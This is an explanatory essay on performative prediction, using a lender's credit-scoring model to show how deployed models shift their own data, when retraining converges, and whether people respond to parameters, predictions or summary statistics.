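# What people respond to when a predictive model is deployed: exact parameters, predictions or summary statistics

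## How a deployed model changes its own data, and what the change may depend on

Performative prediction is the study of predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. For example, a lender might train a model on past loans to estimate each new applicant's risk of default, then use the score to decide whom to accept and what interest rate to charge. Applicants may adjust to the model, and the lender's decisions may alter who repays. These changes can violate the standard machine learning assumption that future applicants will resemble past ones, so a model that fits the old records may not fit the new ones.

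Applicants adjust by changing their features, the recorded facts from which the model computes a score. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, describe a bank whose model has learned that people with more open credit lines tend to repay. Some applicants then open extra credit lines to get a loan, and the number of credit lines no longer predicts repayment as it did before. How much damage such changes do depends on whether the applicants' risk changes too. An applicant who pays off debts may really have become safer, in which case the old relation between debt and default still holds for her. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, formally distinguish genuine improvement, which changes the mix of features but not the chance of repayment at given features, from manipulation, which can change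 both.

American mortgage data suggest that a good deal of the adjustment makes borrowers look safer without making them equally safe. *Credit Score Doctors* (Hu, Huang and Simonov, 2020) compares two groups of people who bought a first home between 2000 and 2012: those whose credit score had recently risen across a cutoff that lenders use, and those who had stayed in the same score band. Among subprime borrowers, 32.62% of those who had crossed a cutoff were delinquent one year after purchase, compared with 24.37% of those who had not. Across the sample, a gap remained after controlling for current score, state and year. Some buyers may have worked on their scores, and others may have bought when their score happened to be high. The data do not fully separate the two, although few people in those years could watch their scores closely enough to time a purchase. Either way, the score at purchase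 made these buyers look safer than they were. Because the cutoffs were in place throughout, this is evidence that people react to cutoffs, but it does not compare behaviour before and after a lender deployed a model.

A risk score can also affect default through the interest rate, without any action by the applicant. A high-risk score brings a higher rate, which increases payments and makes default more likely. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, report an experiment that randomly assigned 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card to annual rates between 15% and 45% for 26 months. Over that period 19% defaulted, and cutting the rate from 45% to 15% lowered default by 2.5 percentage points. Regulators at the central bank had predicted a drop of 8.6 points. The rate had no effect on default among the newest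 borrowers, and losing a formal job raised default about seven times as much as the 30-point difference in rates did. In this population, then, the effect was modest even for a very large change in rate. The experiment also tests only the step from rate to default, because it assigned rates at random and not by risk score.

In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that lenders account for the effect of interest rates on default by predicting default conditional on the rate charged. They regard strategic changes to features as harder to fix.

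### The distribution map, stability and optimality

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the founding paper, describes both routes in the same way. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that training adjusts, and z = (x, y) is one applicant's features x and outcome y. The distribution map D takes θ to D(θ), the distribution of features and outcomes that follows when the lender deploys the model with those parameters. The definition does not specify how deployment changes the data, so D can include the effects of gamed features and costlier loans, as well as any change in who applies. The base distribution is the distribution of the data before any model is deployed. The lender usually does not know D and sees D(θ) only for the models it has tried.

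Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss, a number that measures how badly model θ does on case z. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here θ occurs in both the loss and the distribution, so there are two standards for a good model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on D(θ*), the distribution that deploying θ* produces. When a lender's model goes stale, the obvious procedure is repeated retraining. The lender deploys θ₀, collects data from D(θ₀), fits θ₁ to those data, deploys θ₁, and so on. A stable model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged, but whether retraining ever reaches one depends on the loss and on how strongly D reacts to the deployed model.

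A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, recast here for the lender, shows stability and optimality coming apart. The default rates are absurdly high, to keep the arithmetic easy. Half the applicants are of a riskier type, x = 1, and half of a safer type, x = −1. The model has one parameter and predicts a default probability of 1/2 + θx. The true probability is

1/2 + 0.2x + 0.2θx.

The term 0.2x does not depend on what the lender does. The term 0.2θx is the interest-rate effect, which makes default more likely among people with high-risk scores and less likely among people with low-risk scores. The loss is the squared difference between the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and the predicted probability.

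The lender starts with θ = 0, a model that gives everyone the same score and so has no effect. The two groups default at 70% and 30%, and the best fit is θ = 0.2. Deploying that model moves the rates to 74% and 26%, so the next fit is 0.24, and the one after is 0.248. Each refit replaces θ by 0.2 + 0.2θ, so θ converges to 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. At this value, the predicted default rates of 75% and 25% match the actual rates, so the lender has no reason to retrain.

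The performative risk in this example is 1/4 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ², which is lowest at θ = 1/3, not at 0.25.

| Model | θ | Predicted default, riskier group | Actual default, riskier group | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the base distribution | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Performatively stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Performatively optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

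The optimal model is optimal only in terms of the chosen loss. Its prediction for the riskier group is wrong by almost seven points, and its prediction for the safer group is wrong by as much in the other direction. It still has a lower loss than the stable model because its exaggerated scores push default rates away from even odds, and outcomes closer to certain are easier to predict. Retraining would change the model, since a lender that deployed θ = 1/3 and refitted would move to about 0.267. More of the riskier applicants also default under the optimal model than under the stable one.

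The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which shares its main title with the founding paper, describes two ways to lower performative risk. Learning means fitting the present data better, and steering means moving the data to where prediction is easier. In the lender's case, going from the stable to the optimal model raises the loss on the present data by about 0.007, but the resulting change in the data lowers the loss by about 0.011, so performative risk falls overall. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also point out that a lender can check stability by refitting on the data it has and seeing whether another model does better. Checking optimality is harder, because present data generally do not show how applicants would respond to a model that nobody has deployed. They compare stable models to echo chambers because refitting on the data a stable model produces gives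 no reason to change it, even though a better model may exist.

When the response is this regular, the lender can calculate the stable model without waiting for retraining to settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies outcomes whose average is a fixed signal plus β times the deployed prediction, and shows that two retraining steps are enough to calculate β, the strength of the feedback. In the example, retraining moves the model from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.24, so β is 0.04/0.2 = 0.2 and the stable model is 0.2/(1 − 0.2) = 0.25. This shortcut relies on the response being linear and staying the same from one round to the next.

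Some distribution maps have no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) recalls an example in which the model is a single number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. When the outcome is 0, θ = 0 minimizes squared loss, but deploying it makes the outcome 1. Retraining then gives θ = 1, which makes the outcome 0 again. Retraining therefore alternates between the two values forever, with the largest possible loss each time, although the optimal θ is 1/2. Such jumps can easily arise when an institution acts on a threshold, such as when a lender rejects everyone above a certain risk.

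The lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so retraining on accepted applicants alone can go badly wrong. Valdrighi and colleagues give an example in which the best parameter for the accepted applicants is at one end of the permitted range and the best parameter for the full population is at the other, even though the data do not respond to the model at all. Most of the theory assumes that the lender sees every outcome.

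It also assumes that people respond fully before the next round. In practice, opening credit lines takes time and news of a model spreads unevenly. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) therefore lets the next distribution depend on the current one as well as on the deployed model.

### What the response may depend on

Older economic theory had little need to ask what people respond to, because a public forecast gave them only one number to react to. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner retell the argument that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon made in the 1950s about such forecasts. A forecaster publishes a number ŷ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is a function R(ŷ) with values in the same range. If R is continuous, at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true after publication. A lender's model instead produces a separate score for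 every applicant, from parameters that may run into the millions. Writing the data distribution after deployment as D(θ) allows the response to depend on every one of those parameters.

Izzo and colleagues doubted that most people react to particular parameter values, since few populations consist mostly of data scientists. They thought people were more likely to respond to a low-dimensional proxy such as a credit score, which would also leave much less to estimate when the model is a large neural network. Kehrenberg and colleagues generalized this remark into the question "How well can users know the institution's model?" and observed that most institutions keep their models private and let users see only predictions. They still used D(θ) for most of their survey because it is more general. The parameters determine the predictions, so a response to the predictions is also a response to the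 parameters.

A model can also affect people who don't know about it. When a lender uses a model's score to set interest rates, the score affects an applicant through the rate she is offered, even if she has never heard of the model. The wider question is which aspects of a model influence the data that follow, whether people notice those aspects or a decision rule passes on their effects.

To make this precise, let s be a summary of the model. The response depends on the model only through s if any two models with the same summary bring about the same data:

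if s(θ) = s(θ′), then D(θ) = D(θ′).

A summary with this property is a response statistic. For example, the model f(x) = a·b·x has two parameters, and the settings (a, b) = (1, 2) and (2, 1) both give f(x) = 2x. A lender that replaced one setting with the other would change nobody's score. If s is the pair (a, b), the definition still allows the default rate to be 20% after the first deployment and 30% after the second. If s is the product a·b, the definition rules out this difference because s is 2 for both settings.

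When the response statistic is a coarser summary of the model, more models must lead to the same data. Suppose the lender rejects everyone with f(x) above 0. Models with a·b = 2 and a·b = 5 then reject the same applicants, although they give them different scores. The two models must therefore lead to the same data if the response statistic is the rejection rate, but may lead to different data if it is the product a·b.

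The literature contains five main candidates for s:

- The exact parameters: s is θ itself, as in the original definition by Perdomo and colleagues.
- The whole prediction function: s is f, the complete assignment of scores to possible applicants, as Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, assume.
- A person's own prediction: for an applicant with features x, s is the single score f(x), as in the setting of Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*.
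- A few statistics of the model's behaviour: s is a short list of numbers, such as the model's accuracy on each group of people in *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025).
- The perceived model: s is what an applicant believes the model to be, perhaps after seeing a handful of other people's decisions, and the belief may be wrong.

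## Responses to the exact parameters

When the response may depend on every parameter of a model, theory needs some limit on how strongly it does so. Without one, two almost identical models could bring about completely different data, and a lender could learn nothing from one deployment about the next. Perdomo and colleagues set the limit by comparing distances. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for any two parameter settings θ and θ′,

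W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The right-hand side is ε times the straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. The left-hand side is the Wasserstein-1 distance, or earth mover's distance, between the two distributions. If each distribution is a heap of earth spread over the possible applicants, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it moves. The distribution moves by 2 if every applicant opens two more credit lines, and by 0.2 if only one in ten does.

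### Why retraining settles when the response is weak

How small ε must be depends on the loss's strong convexity and its smoothness in the data. A loss is γ-strongly convex if its curvature as a function of the parameters is at least γ everywhere, so the slope at a distance r from the minimum is at least γr. It is β-smooth if moving a data point by a distance r changes the slope by at most βr. Roughly, a given change in the data can move the best fit further when β is larger or γ is smaller.

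Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever

εβ/γ < 1,

and that the distance to the stable model shrinks by at least this factor in every round. They also required the slope to change smoothly with the parameters, but the shorter proof in the survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner does without that condition.

The proof compares two deployments, θ and φ. Let G(θ) and G(φ) be the models that the lender gets by refitting after each. G(φ) is at the bottom of the bowl for the data D(φ), so the slope there is zero (if no limit on the permitted parameters gets in the way). Now replace D(φ) with D(θ). The data move by at most ε‖θ − φ‖, so the slope at G(φ) becomes at most βε‖θ − φ‖. The bottom of the new bowl is G(θ). Because the slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the bottom, G(φ) cannot be far from it:

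‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖.

If the ratio is below 1, refitting brings any two models closer together. Each successive refit therefore changes the model less, and the sequence converges to a stable model, which refitting leaves unchanged. There is only one stable model, because if there were two, refitting would bring them closer together instead of leaving them unchanged.

In the lender example with a single parameter, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.2, so the ratio is 0.2. Each refit did shrink the distance from the stable value, 0.25, to a fifth of what it had been. The ratio also determines how long a lender may have to wait. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. At 0.99, halving it can take 69 rounds, and each round may take years because the lender must wait for loans to be repaid or to default.

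Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. Suppose the model is a single number θ, the outcome is 1 + εθ and the loss is (y − θ)². Here β equals γ, so the ratio is ε, and each refit replaces θ by 1 + εθ. With ε = 1, there is no stable model. With ε = 2, θ = −1 is stable, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15. Strong convexity matters even when the response is tiny. If the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is εθ, the loss is linear in θ and so not strongly convex. Retraining then switches θ between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

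A lender can add curvature and raise γ by penalising large parameters. The penalty also changes what the lender is minimising, and Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a heavy penalty can eliminate the stable models worth finding.

The worst-case rate of convergence for plain retraining cannot be improved either. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, take the loss (γ/2)‖θ − (β/γ)z‖² and draw z from a normal distribution centred on εθ. The best fit is β/γ times the average of z, so each refit multiplies θ by exactly εβ/γ, and no faster rate can be proved from the same assumptions. Convergence may be faster on particular problems, or with methods that also use data from earlier deployments.

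*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) uses the condition to show that retraining leads towards equilibrium when the model has continuous parameters. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition when only part of the data responds. If at least a share α of the data is unaffected by the model, the ratio falls to 1 − α times its original value. A lender with half its data unaffected could therefore tolerate twice the sensitivity.

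### What convergence does not guarantee

Retraining may converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues bounded the distance between stable and optimal models by 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives cases in which this bound is too loose to be useful. In one, the data point is z = εθ and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, so β and γ are both 1. With ε = 0.75, each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so retraining converges to θ = 0, consistent with the theorem. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0, so the lender ends up with the worst model available.

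Miller and colleagues found that this cannot happen when ε is at most γ/(2β), half the threshold for retraining. Their result also requires a distribution map under which data from any model between two others is no harder to predict than the corresponding blend of the data from those two. The performative risk is then convex, and a lender can look for the optimal model by moving downhill from any starting point.

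Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, the threshold for retraining. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method, so a cleverer procedure than retraining is unlikely to be feasible in general. The result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the response is a linear function of the parameters plus a constant. The difficulty in that case comes from limits on the parameters, since without them a stable model can be found by solving a system of linear equations. They also proved that any method based on refitting needs exponentially many refits in the worst case.

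These results concern a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo showed that a lender that chooses at random among several models needs no limit on sensitivity. The lender runs a learning algorithm, such as gradient descent on a convex loss, whose long-run average loss is no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. It then deploys one of the resulting models at random. On the data that this mixture brings about, no single model has a noticeably lower average loss than the mixture.

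For example, retraining alternated forever when the outcome was 0 for θ above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. In that case, a coin toss between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.51 is almost stable. The outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the average loss is about 0.255, compared with 0.25 for the best fixed prediction on that same mix of outcomes. A lender that only wants stability and can randomise therefore doesn't need the assumption about sensitivity. However, a stable mixture can still have high performative risk, just as a stable single model can.

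### Applicants who know the scoring rule

The assumption that people respond to exact parameters draws heavily on strategic classification, in which people change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant. The Contestant knows the classifier and the cost of every possible change of features, and chooses the change with the highest payoff.

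For a linear score the best change takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose an applicant with features x receives the score θ·x, the sum of her features multiplied by their weights, and wants it to be high. Moving her features from x to x′ costs ‖x′ − x‖²/(2c), so a larger c means that change is cheaper. She chooses x′ to maximise

θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2c).

The derivative with respect to x′ is θ − (x′ − x)/c. Setting it to zero gives

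x′ = x + cθ.

If the weights are 3 and 1 and c is 0.1, she raises the first feature by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. Raising either feature further would not be worth the gain in her score.

Under another model θ′, the same applicant would have moved to x + cθ′, which is c‖θ − θ′‖ away from x + cθ. This is true of every applicant, so shifting each of them by that distance turns one distribution into the other. No rearrangement can have a shorter average distance, because the means of the two distributions are that far apart. The sensitivity is therefore exactly c. If outcomes stay as they were, as this literature usually assumes, the data's response to a change in the model depends only on how hard it is for applicants to change their features.

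In this derivation everyone moves by the same amount, whether she is close to being accepted or far from it, because each extra point of score is worth the same to her. Kehrenberg and colleagues instead describe a loan applicant who gains 1 if the loan is accepted and nothing otherwise. She would move just far enough to cross the cutoff if that was worth it to her, and would otherwise stay put. The formula x + cθ is convenient, but it describes people who face a yes-or-no decision poorly.

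Perdomo and colleagues used the same formula in a semi-synthetic experiment on 18,357 real credit records. Their score measured default risk, so the simulated applicants moved in the opposite direction, to x − εθ. Applicants could change three of the ten features: the number of open credit lines, the share of available credit in use and the number of real estate loans. Retraining a logistic regression converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large.

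The theorem's condition was a poor guide to where retraining stopped converging. With γ about 0.054 and β at least 2, the guarantee could cover values of ε only up to about 0.027, and only one of the values tried, 0.01, met the condition. When single steps of gradient descent replaced full refits, none of the values met the corresponding condition, yet the procedure still converged for the small ones. A ratio εβ/γ above 1 is therefore weak evidence that retraining will fail on a particular dataset. The experiment gives no evidence about how real applicants respond, because the response was programmed.

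The response x + cθ shifts the whole population without changing the shape of its distribution. Miller and colleagues call a distribution map of this kind a location family. Its general form is

z = z₀ + Mθ,

where z₀ comes from a fixed distribution and M is a matrix that turns parameters into shifts. Knowing that the response has this form can be worth more than knowing that it is weak. Take again the outcome 1 + 2θ with loss (y − θ)², for which retraining ran off to 1, 3, 7 and 15. The performative risk is (1 + θ)², a perfectly ordinary bowl with its bottom at θ = −1. A lender that knew the response to be linear could deploy θ = 0 and θ = 1, see outcomes of 1 and 3, infer the rule and go straight to −1, where the loss is zero.

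Miller and colleagues generalised both parts of this. They showed that in location families the performative risk can be convex no matter how strong the response is. They also proposed a two-stage method, in which the lender first estimates the distribution map and then minimises the performative risk as if the estimate were exact. For location families, they proved that this method needs considerably less data than a generic search that only compares the risks of deployed models. This advantage depends on the assumed form being right. If applicants respond only near the cutoff, a linear estimate will be wrong, and more data from the same few deployments will not correct the error.

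### The same response in other parameters

In a linear model, there is little difference between responding to the parameters and responding to the model's behaviour. If the features can vary independently, two linear models that give every possible applicant the same score must have the same weights. Anyone who can obtain scores for hypothetical applicants can find a feature's weight by raising that feature by one unit and seeing how much the score changes.

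The guarantee for retraining depends on how the lender parameterizes the model. A model with two parameters, the loss ½‖θ − z‖² and the response z = 0.5θ has γ = 1, β = 1 and ε = 0.5, so the ratio εβ/γ is 0.5. The best fit is θ = z, so each refit halves θ, and the stable model is θ = 0.

We can describe the same models by new parameters φ, where θ₁ = φ₁ and θ₂ = 2φ₂, or θ = Kφ with K = diag(1, 2). The loss becomes ½‖Kφ − z‖² and the response becomes z = 0.5Kφ. The curvature is 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second, so γ, the smaller of the two, is 1. A change in z now changes the gradient by up to twice as much as before, so β is 2. A unit change in φ₂ moves the data by 1, so ε is 1.

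| | Written in θ | Written in φ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong convexity γ | 1 | 1 |
| Smoothness in the data β | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitivity ε | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ratio εβ/γ | 0.5 | 2 |
| Distance left after one refit | half | half |

The ratio has risen from 0.5 to 2, so the guarantee no longer applies. But the lender deploys the same models, applicants respond in the same way, and each refit still halves the distance to the stable model.

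The guarantee disappears because each constant is a worst case over all directions, and the worst cases can occur in different directions. In φ, the low curvature comes from the first parameter and the high sensitivity from the second. If K had stretched both parameters equally, the ratio would have stayed at 0.5. In general, the ratio grows with the square of how many times larger the largest stretch is than the smallest, so a tenfold difference would raise it from 0.5 to 50. Stretches of this size are routine. A lender that starts recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies the weight on income by 1,000 (and also changes the distances between applicants).

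This is consistent with the proof that the condition is tight, which shows that some problem with a given ratio converges no faster than the ratio implies. The rescaled problem converges much faster. For a lender, a ratio above 1 may be a reason to try other units before concluding that the response is too strong.

Redundant parameters cause a bigger problem than units do. In the model f(x) = a·b·x, suppose people respond only to the product a·b, and raising it by 1 moves the data by 0.5. The settings (100, 0.01) and (100, 0.02) are only 0.01 apart, but their products are 1 and 2. The data therefore move by 0.5 for a parameter change of 0.01, which requires a sensitivity of at least 50. With a = 1,000, it would have to be at least 500, and if a can be arbitrarily large, no finite ε is enough. A mild response to the model's behaviour can therefore violate the assumption when the lender measures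 changes in the model by its parameters.

The loss also fails the theory's requirement of strong convexity. If the best product is 2, then (1, 2) and (2, 1) both minimise the loss, but the point halfway between them, (1.5, 1.5), has a product of 2.25 and a higher loss. A convex loss cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not even convex. Neural networks have the same redundancy on a large scale, since swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but none of the predictions. Mofakhami and colleagues object to the original theory because strong convexity in the parameters does not hold for neural networks and because, in their view, the predictions matter at deployment, not the parameters that produced them. They therefore measured sensitivity in predictions.

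### When people do respond to the parameters

The assumption that people respond to a model's exact parameters holds when the parameters are public and people act on them. For example, a visa scheme that awards a published number of points for age, education and language skills is a linear model with public weights, so applicants can work out which exam is worth taking. People might also respond to how the formula is written, such as by reacting to a listed factor that never changes anyone's total.

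An adversary who holds the weights of a complex model responds to the exact parameters only if what they do with the weights depends on more than the model's outputs. A spammer with a copy of an email filter can calculate exactly which change to a message would lower its spam score most. Any filter that gives every message the same score would yield the same answer, so the spammer is responding to the filter's behaviour, with perfect knowledge of it. The parameters themselves matter for some other uses, such as training the copy further to build a new tool, because two networks with identical outputs can develop differently under further training.

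Neither case applies to most institutions, so the usual defence of D(θ) is that it is general. If people respond to a summary s(θ) of the model, then D(θ) = R(s(θ)), where R is the response to the summary. A theorem that holds for every D(θ) therefore holds for all five candidates. This includes an impression that people form from a few examples, as long as D averages over which examples they see.

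The defence is sound for results that need no further assumption, such as the one on random mixtures, but weaker for results that need a bound on sensitivity. If R moves the data by at most r per unit of s, and s changes by at most k per unit of θ, then the data's sensitivity to θ is at most rk. But k may be very large or infinite, as in the model a·b·x, and the guarantee then fails for reasons unrelated to how people respond. D(θ) also leaves out the influence of earlier models and of competing lenders, so researchers have had to extend the framework to include them.

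A more general model of the response also takes more deployments to learn. In a location family with d parameters, the lender has to see how the data shift as the parameters change in each of d directions, which takes d + 1 deployments even without sampling noise. That is eleven deployments for ten weights and a million and one for a network with a million parameters. If the lender already knows that applicants follow x + cθ, only c is unknown, and two deployments are enough.

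A bound on sensitivity allows some inference about undeployed models, even without an assumed form for how the data respond. Suppose that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most 1, and that ε is 0.1. The deployed model has a loss of 0.20, and another model, 0.5 away in parameters, has a loss of 0.30 on the present data. Deploying the second model would move the data by at most 0.05, so its performative risk would be at least 0.25. Since this is higher than 0.20, the lender can rule the model out without trying it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that builds on this kind of reasoning.

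This reasoning helps only where the bound is informative, which is near models the lender has already tried. With many parameters, most models are far from any of these. According to Mofakhami and colleagues, searching for a model within δ of the optimum takes on the order of 1/δᵈ refits, where d is a measure of dimension. With δ = 0.1 and d = 10, that is on the order of ten billion refits. By contrast, the number of refits needed to converge to a stable model grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

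Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has recorded a real distribution map by deploying one model after another. Such a study would be expensive, and trying out lending rules on people raises ethical concerns. The record would also cover only the models that the researchers had tried, and the data would apply to only one kind of model, because a list of parameters has a meaning only within a given architecture. If a lender assumes only that the response depends on θ, it cannot use years of records on how applicants reacted to a logistic regression to predict how they would react to a neural network, even if the network gave every applicant the same score as the regression did.

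## Responses to the whole prediction function

If applicants responded to their scores and not to the parameters behind them, a lender could use records of how they responded to a logistic regression to predict how they would respond to a neural network. Mofakhami and colleagues assume that people respond this way. They write the distribution map as D(f), where f is the prediction function, so two models that give every applicant the same score lead to the same data distribution.

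One person's outcome may still depend on the predictions for everyone else, which locality would rule out. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a navigation system that predicts the fastest route. One driver's travel time depends on where the system has sent all the other drivers, although traffic does not depend on the system's parameters.

### The four assumptions

The theory again needs a limit on how strongly the data respond, now in terms of predictions. Mofakhami and colleagues measure the distance between two prediction functions f and h by the average squared difference in their predictions:

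‖f − h‖² = ∫ ‖f(x) − h(x)‖² p(x) dx,

where p is the density of the features in the base distribution. If two models disagree by 0.1 about half the applicants and agree about the rest, the average is 0.005 and the models are about 0.07 apart. Rescaling a weight or swapping two hidden units changes no predictions, as long as the rest of the model compensates, so it does not affect this distance.

For the data, they replace the earth mover's distance with the Pearson χ² divergence,

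χ²(D(h), D(f)) = ∫ (p_h(z) − p_f(z))² / p_f(z) dz,

where p_f(z) is the density of case z after the lender deploys f. Suppose the riskier type makes up 50% of applicants under f and 60% under h. The divergence is 0.1²/0.5 + 0.1²/0.5 = 0.04. It depends on how much more or less common each kind of case becomes, and not on how far anyone has moved. Recording income in thousands of dollars therefore leaves it unchanged.

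The convergence theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Sensitivity in predictions: χ²(D(h), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − h‖². Similar predictions bring about similar data. This ε is a different number from the sensitivity to parameters.
- Bounded norm ratio: ‖f − h‖² ≤ C‖f − h‖²_k for every model k that the lender might deploy, where the subscript means averaging over the applicants in D(k) instead of the base distribution. No deployment may drive away nearly all the people on whom two models disagree. If every type of applicant keeps at least a tenth of its original share, C = 10 is enough.
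- Strong convexity in the prediction: ℓ(a, y) ≥ ℓ(b, y) + (a − b)·ℓ′(b, y) + (γ/2)‖a − b‖² for any predictions a and b, where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss as the prediction changes. The loss has a curvature of at least γ.
- Bounded slope: ‖ℓ′(f(x), y)‖ ≤ M for every model and every case.

The last two conditions are easy to satisfy. The squared error ½(f(x) − y)² has γ = 1, and M is at most 1 for probabilities. Logarithmic loss satisfies both only if predictions stay away from 0 and 1, because its slope is otherwise unbounded.

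### The theorem for a convex class of functions

The first part of the theorem applies when the lender chooses from a convex class of functions, meaning that the average of any two functions in the class also belongs to it. Let G again stand for one refit. Then

‖G(f) − G(h)‖ ≤ (√(Cε)M/γ)‖f − h‖.

If √(Cε)M/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable prediction function, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most this ratio. The corresponding ratio for responses to parameters is εβ/γ. Many parameter settings may produce the same stable function.

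The lender with one parameter from the first example meets this condition if θ is limited to values between 0 and 0.5, which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. The mix of applicants never changes, so C is 1. Changing θ by Δ moves every prediction by Δ and every default rate by 0.2Δ, up or down. For a default rate q, the divergence is (0.2Δ)²/(q(1 − q)). The rates lie between 20% and 80%, so q(1 − q) is at least 0.16 and ε is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. With squared error, M/γ equals the largest possible error, which is 1. The ratio is √0.25 = 0.5, so the theorem guarantees that each refit at least halves the distance to the stable model, though each refit actually cuts it to a fifth.

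The proof compares the slope of the expected loss on two datasets. It takes the slope at G(h) in the direction of d = G(f) − G(h), the difference between the two refitted functions.

On the data D(h), this slope cannot be negative. The class is convex, so the lender could mix a little of G(f) into G(h), but this cannot lower the loss because G(h) is already the best fit. On the data D(f), the best fit is G(f), which lies in the direction d from G(h). Because the loss has curvature γ, the slope at G(h) on this data is at most −γ‖d‖²_f. Replacing D(h) with D(f) therefore changes the slope by at least γ‖d‖²_f.

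But a change in the data can alter the slope only so much. The slope is an average over cases, and each case contributes at most M‖d(x)‖. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the change is at most M‖d‖_f times the square root of χ²(D(h), D(f)). Comparing the two bounds and dividing by γ‖d‖_f gives

‖G(f) − G(h)‖_f ≤ (M/γ)√χ²(D(h), D(f)) ≤ (√ε M/γ)‖f − h‖.

The left-hand side averages over D(f) and the right-hand side over the base distribution. Converting one into the other costs the factor √C.

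This argument does not use the parameters, so the loss need not be convex in them. Mixing two models here means averaging their predictions. In the model a·b·x, averaging the settings (1, 2) and (2, 1) gave 2.25x, which was worse than either. Averaging their predictions gives 2x, the function that both settings already produce. The theorem instead requires convexity in the predictions, and retraining can still fail without it. The loss yθ, which made retraining alternate between −1 and 1, is also linear in the prediction when the prediction is θ, so the new theorem does not cover it either.

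### The theorem for neural networks

Networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, because averaging the outputs of two networks with six hidden units generally gives a function that no such network can produce. Mofakhami and colleagues proved a second result for such classes, which holds only for squared error. They assume that whatever model the lender deploys, some network in the class comes within κ of the best possible prediction function for the resulting data. That function gives each applicant the average outcome among people with the same features. They also assume a bound on the norm ratio in the other direction, c‖f − h‖²_k ≤ ‖f − h‖².

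The condition for convergence is then

2√(Cε)M/γ < 1.

The factor of 2 arises because the lender can no longer mix two refitted functions, so the proof can use only half of the curvature. Retraining converges to a neighbourhood of f*, the function that would be stable if the lender could choose any function at all. In each round, the distance to f* is at most 2√(Cε)M/γ times the previous distance, plus

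(3√(Cε)M/γ + 2C/(γc) + √(C/c))κ.

A larger network can make κ smaller and so shrink the neighbourhood. The theorem does not show whether successive networks converge or keep changing inside the neighbourhood.

The theorem also assumes that the lender finds the best-fitting network in each round. The proof doesn't require the loss to be convex in the parameters to handle feedback, but without that convexity, gradient descent may stop at a worse network.

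Other researchers have kept the dependence on parameters and looked for other ways to handle nonlinear models. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) applies a fixed nonlinear transformation to the features, fits a score that is linear in θ, and redefines sensitivity to match. *SPRINT* is one of several works on gradient methods for smooth losses that need not be convex. These methods are designed to reach a weaker kind of stability, in which the gradient of the loss is zero on the data that the deployed model produces, although other parameters may fit that data better.

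### What the χ² divergence rules out

The χ² divergence is infinite if h leads to cases that never occur under f. Finite sensitivity therefore requires all deployments to produce data with the same support (the set of cases that can occur). Many strategic responses violate this. Suppose applicants raise their score to exactly the cutoff. If the lender moves the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.51, they gather at 0.51 instead. Nobody has moved far, so the earth mover's distance is small, but the χ² divergence is infinite.

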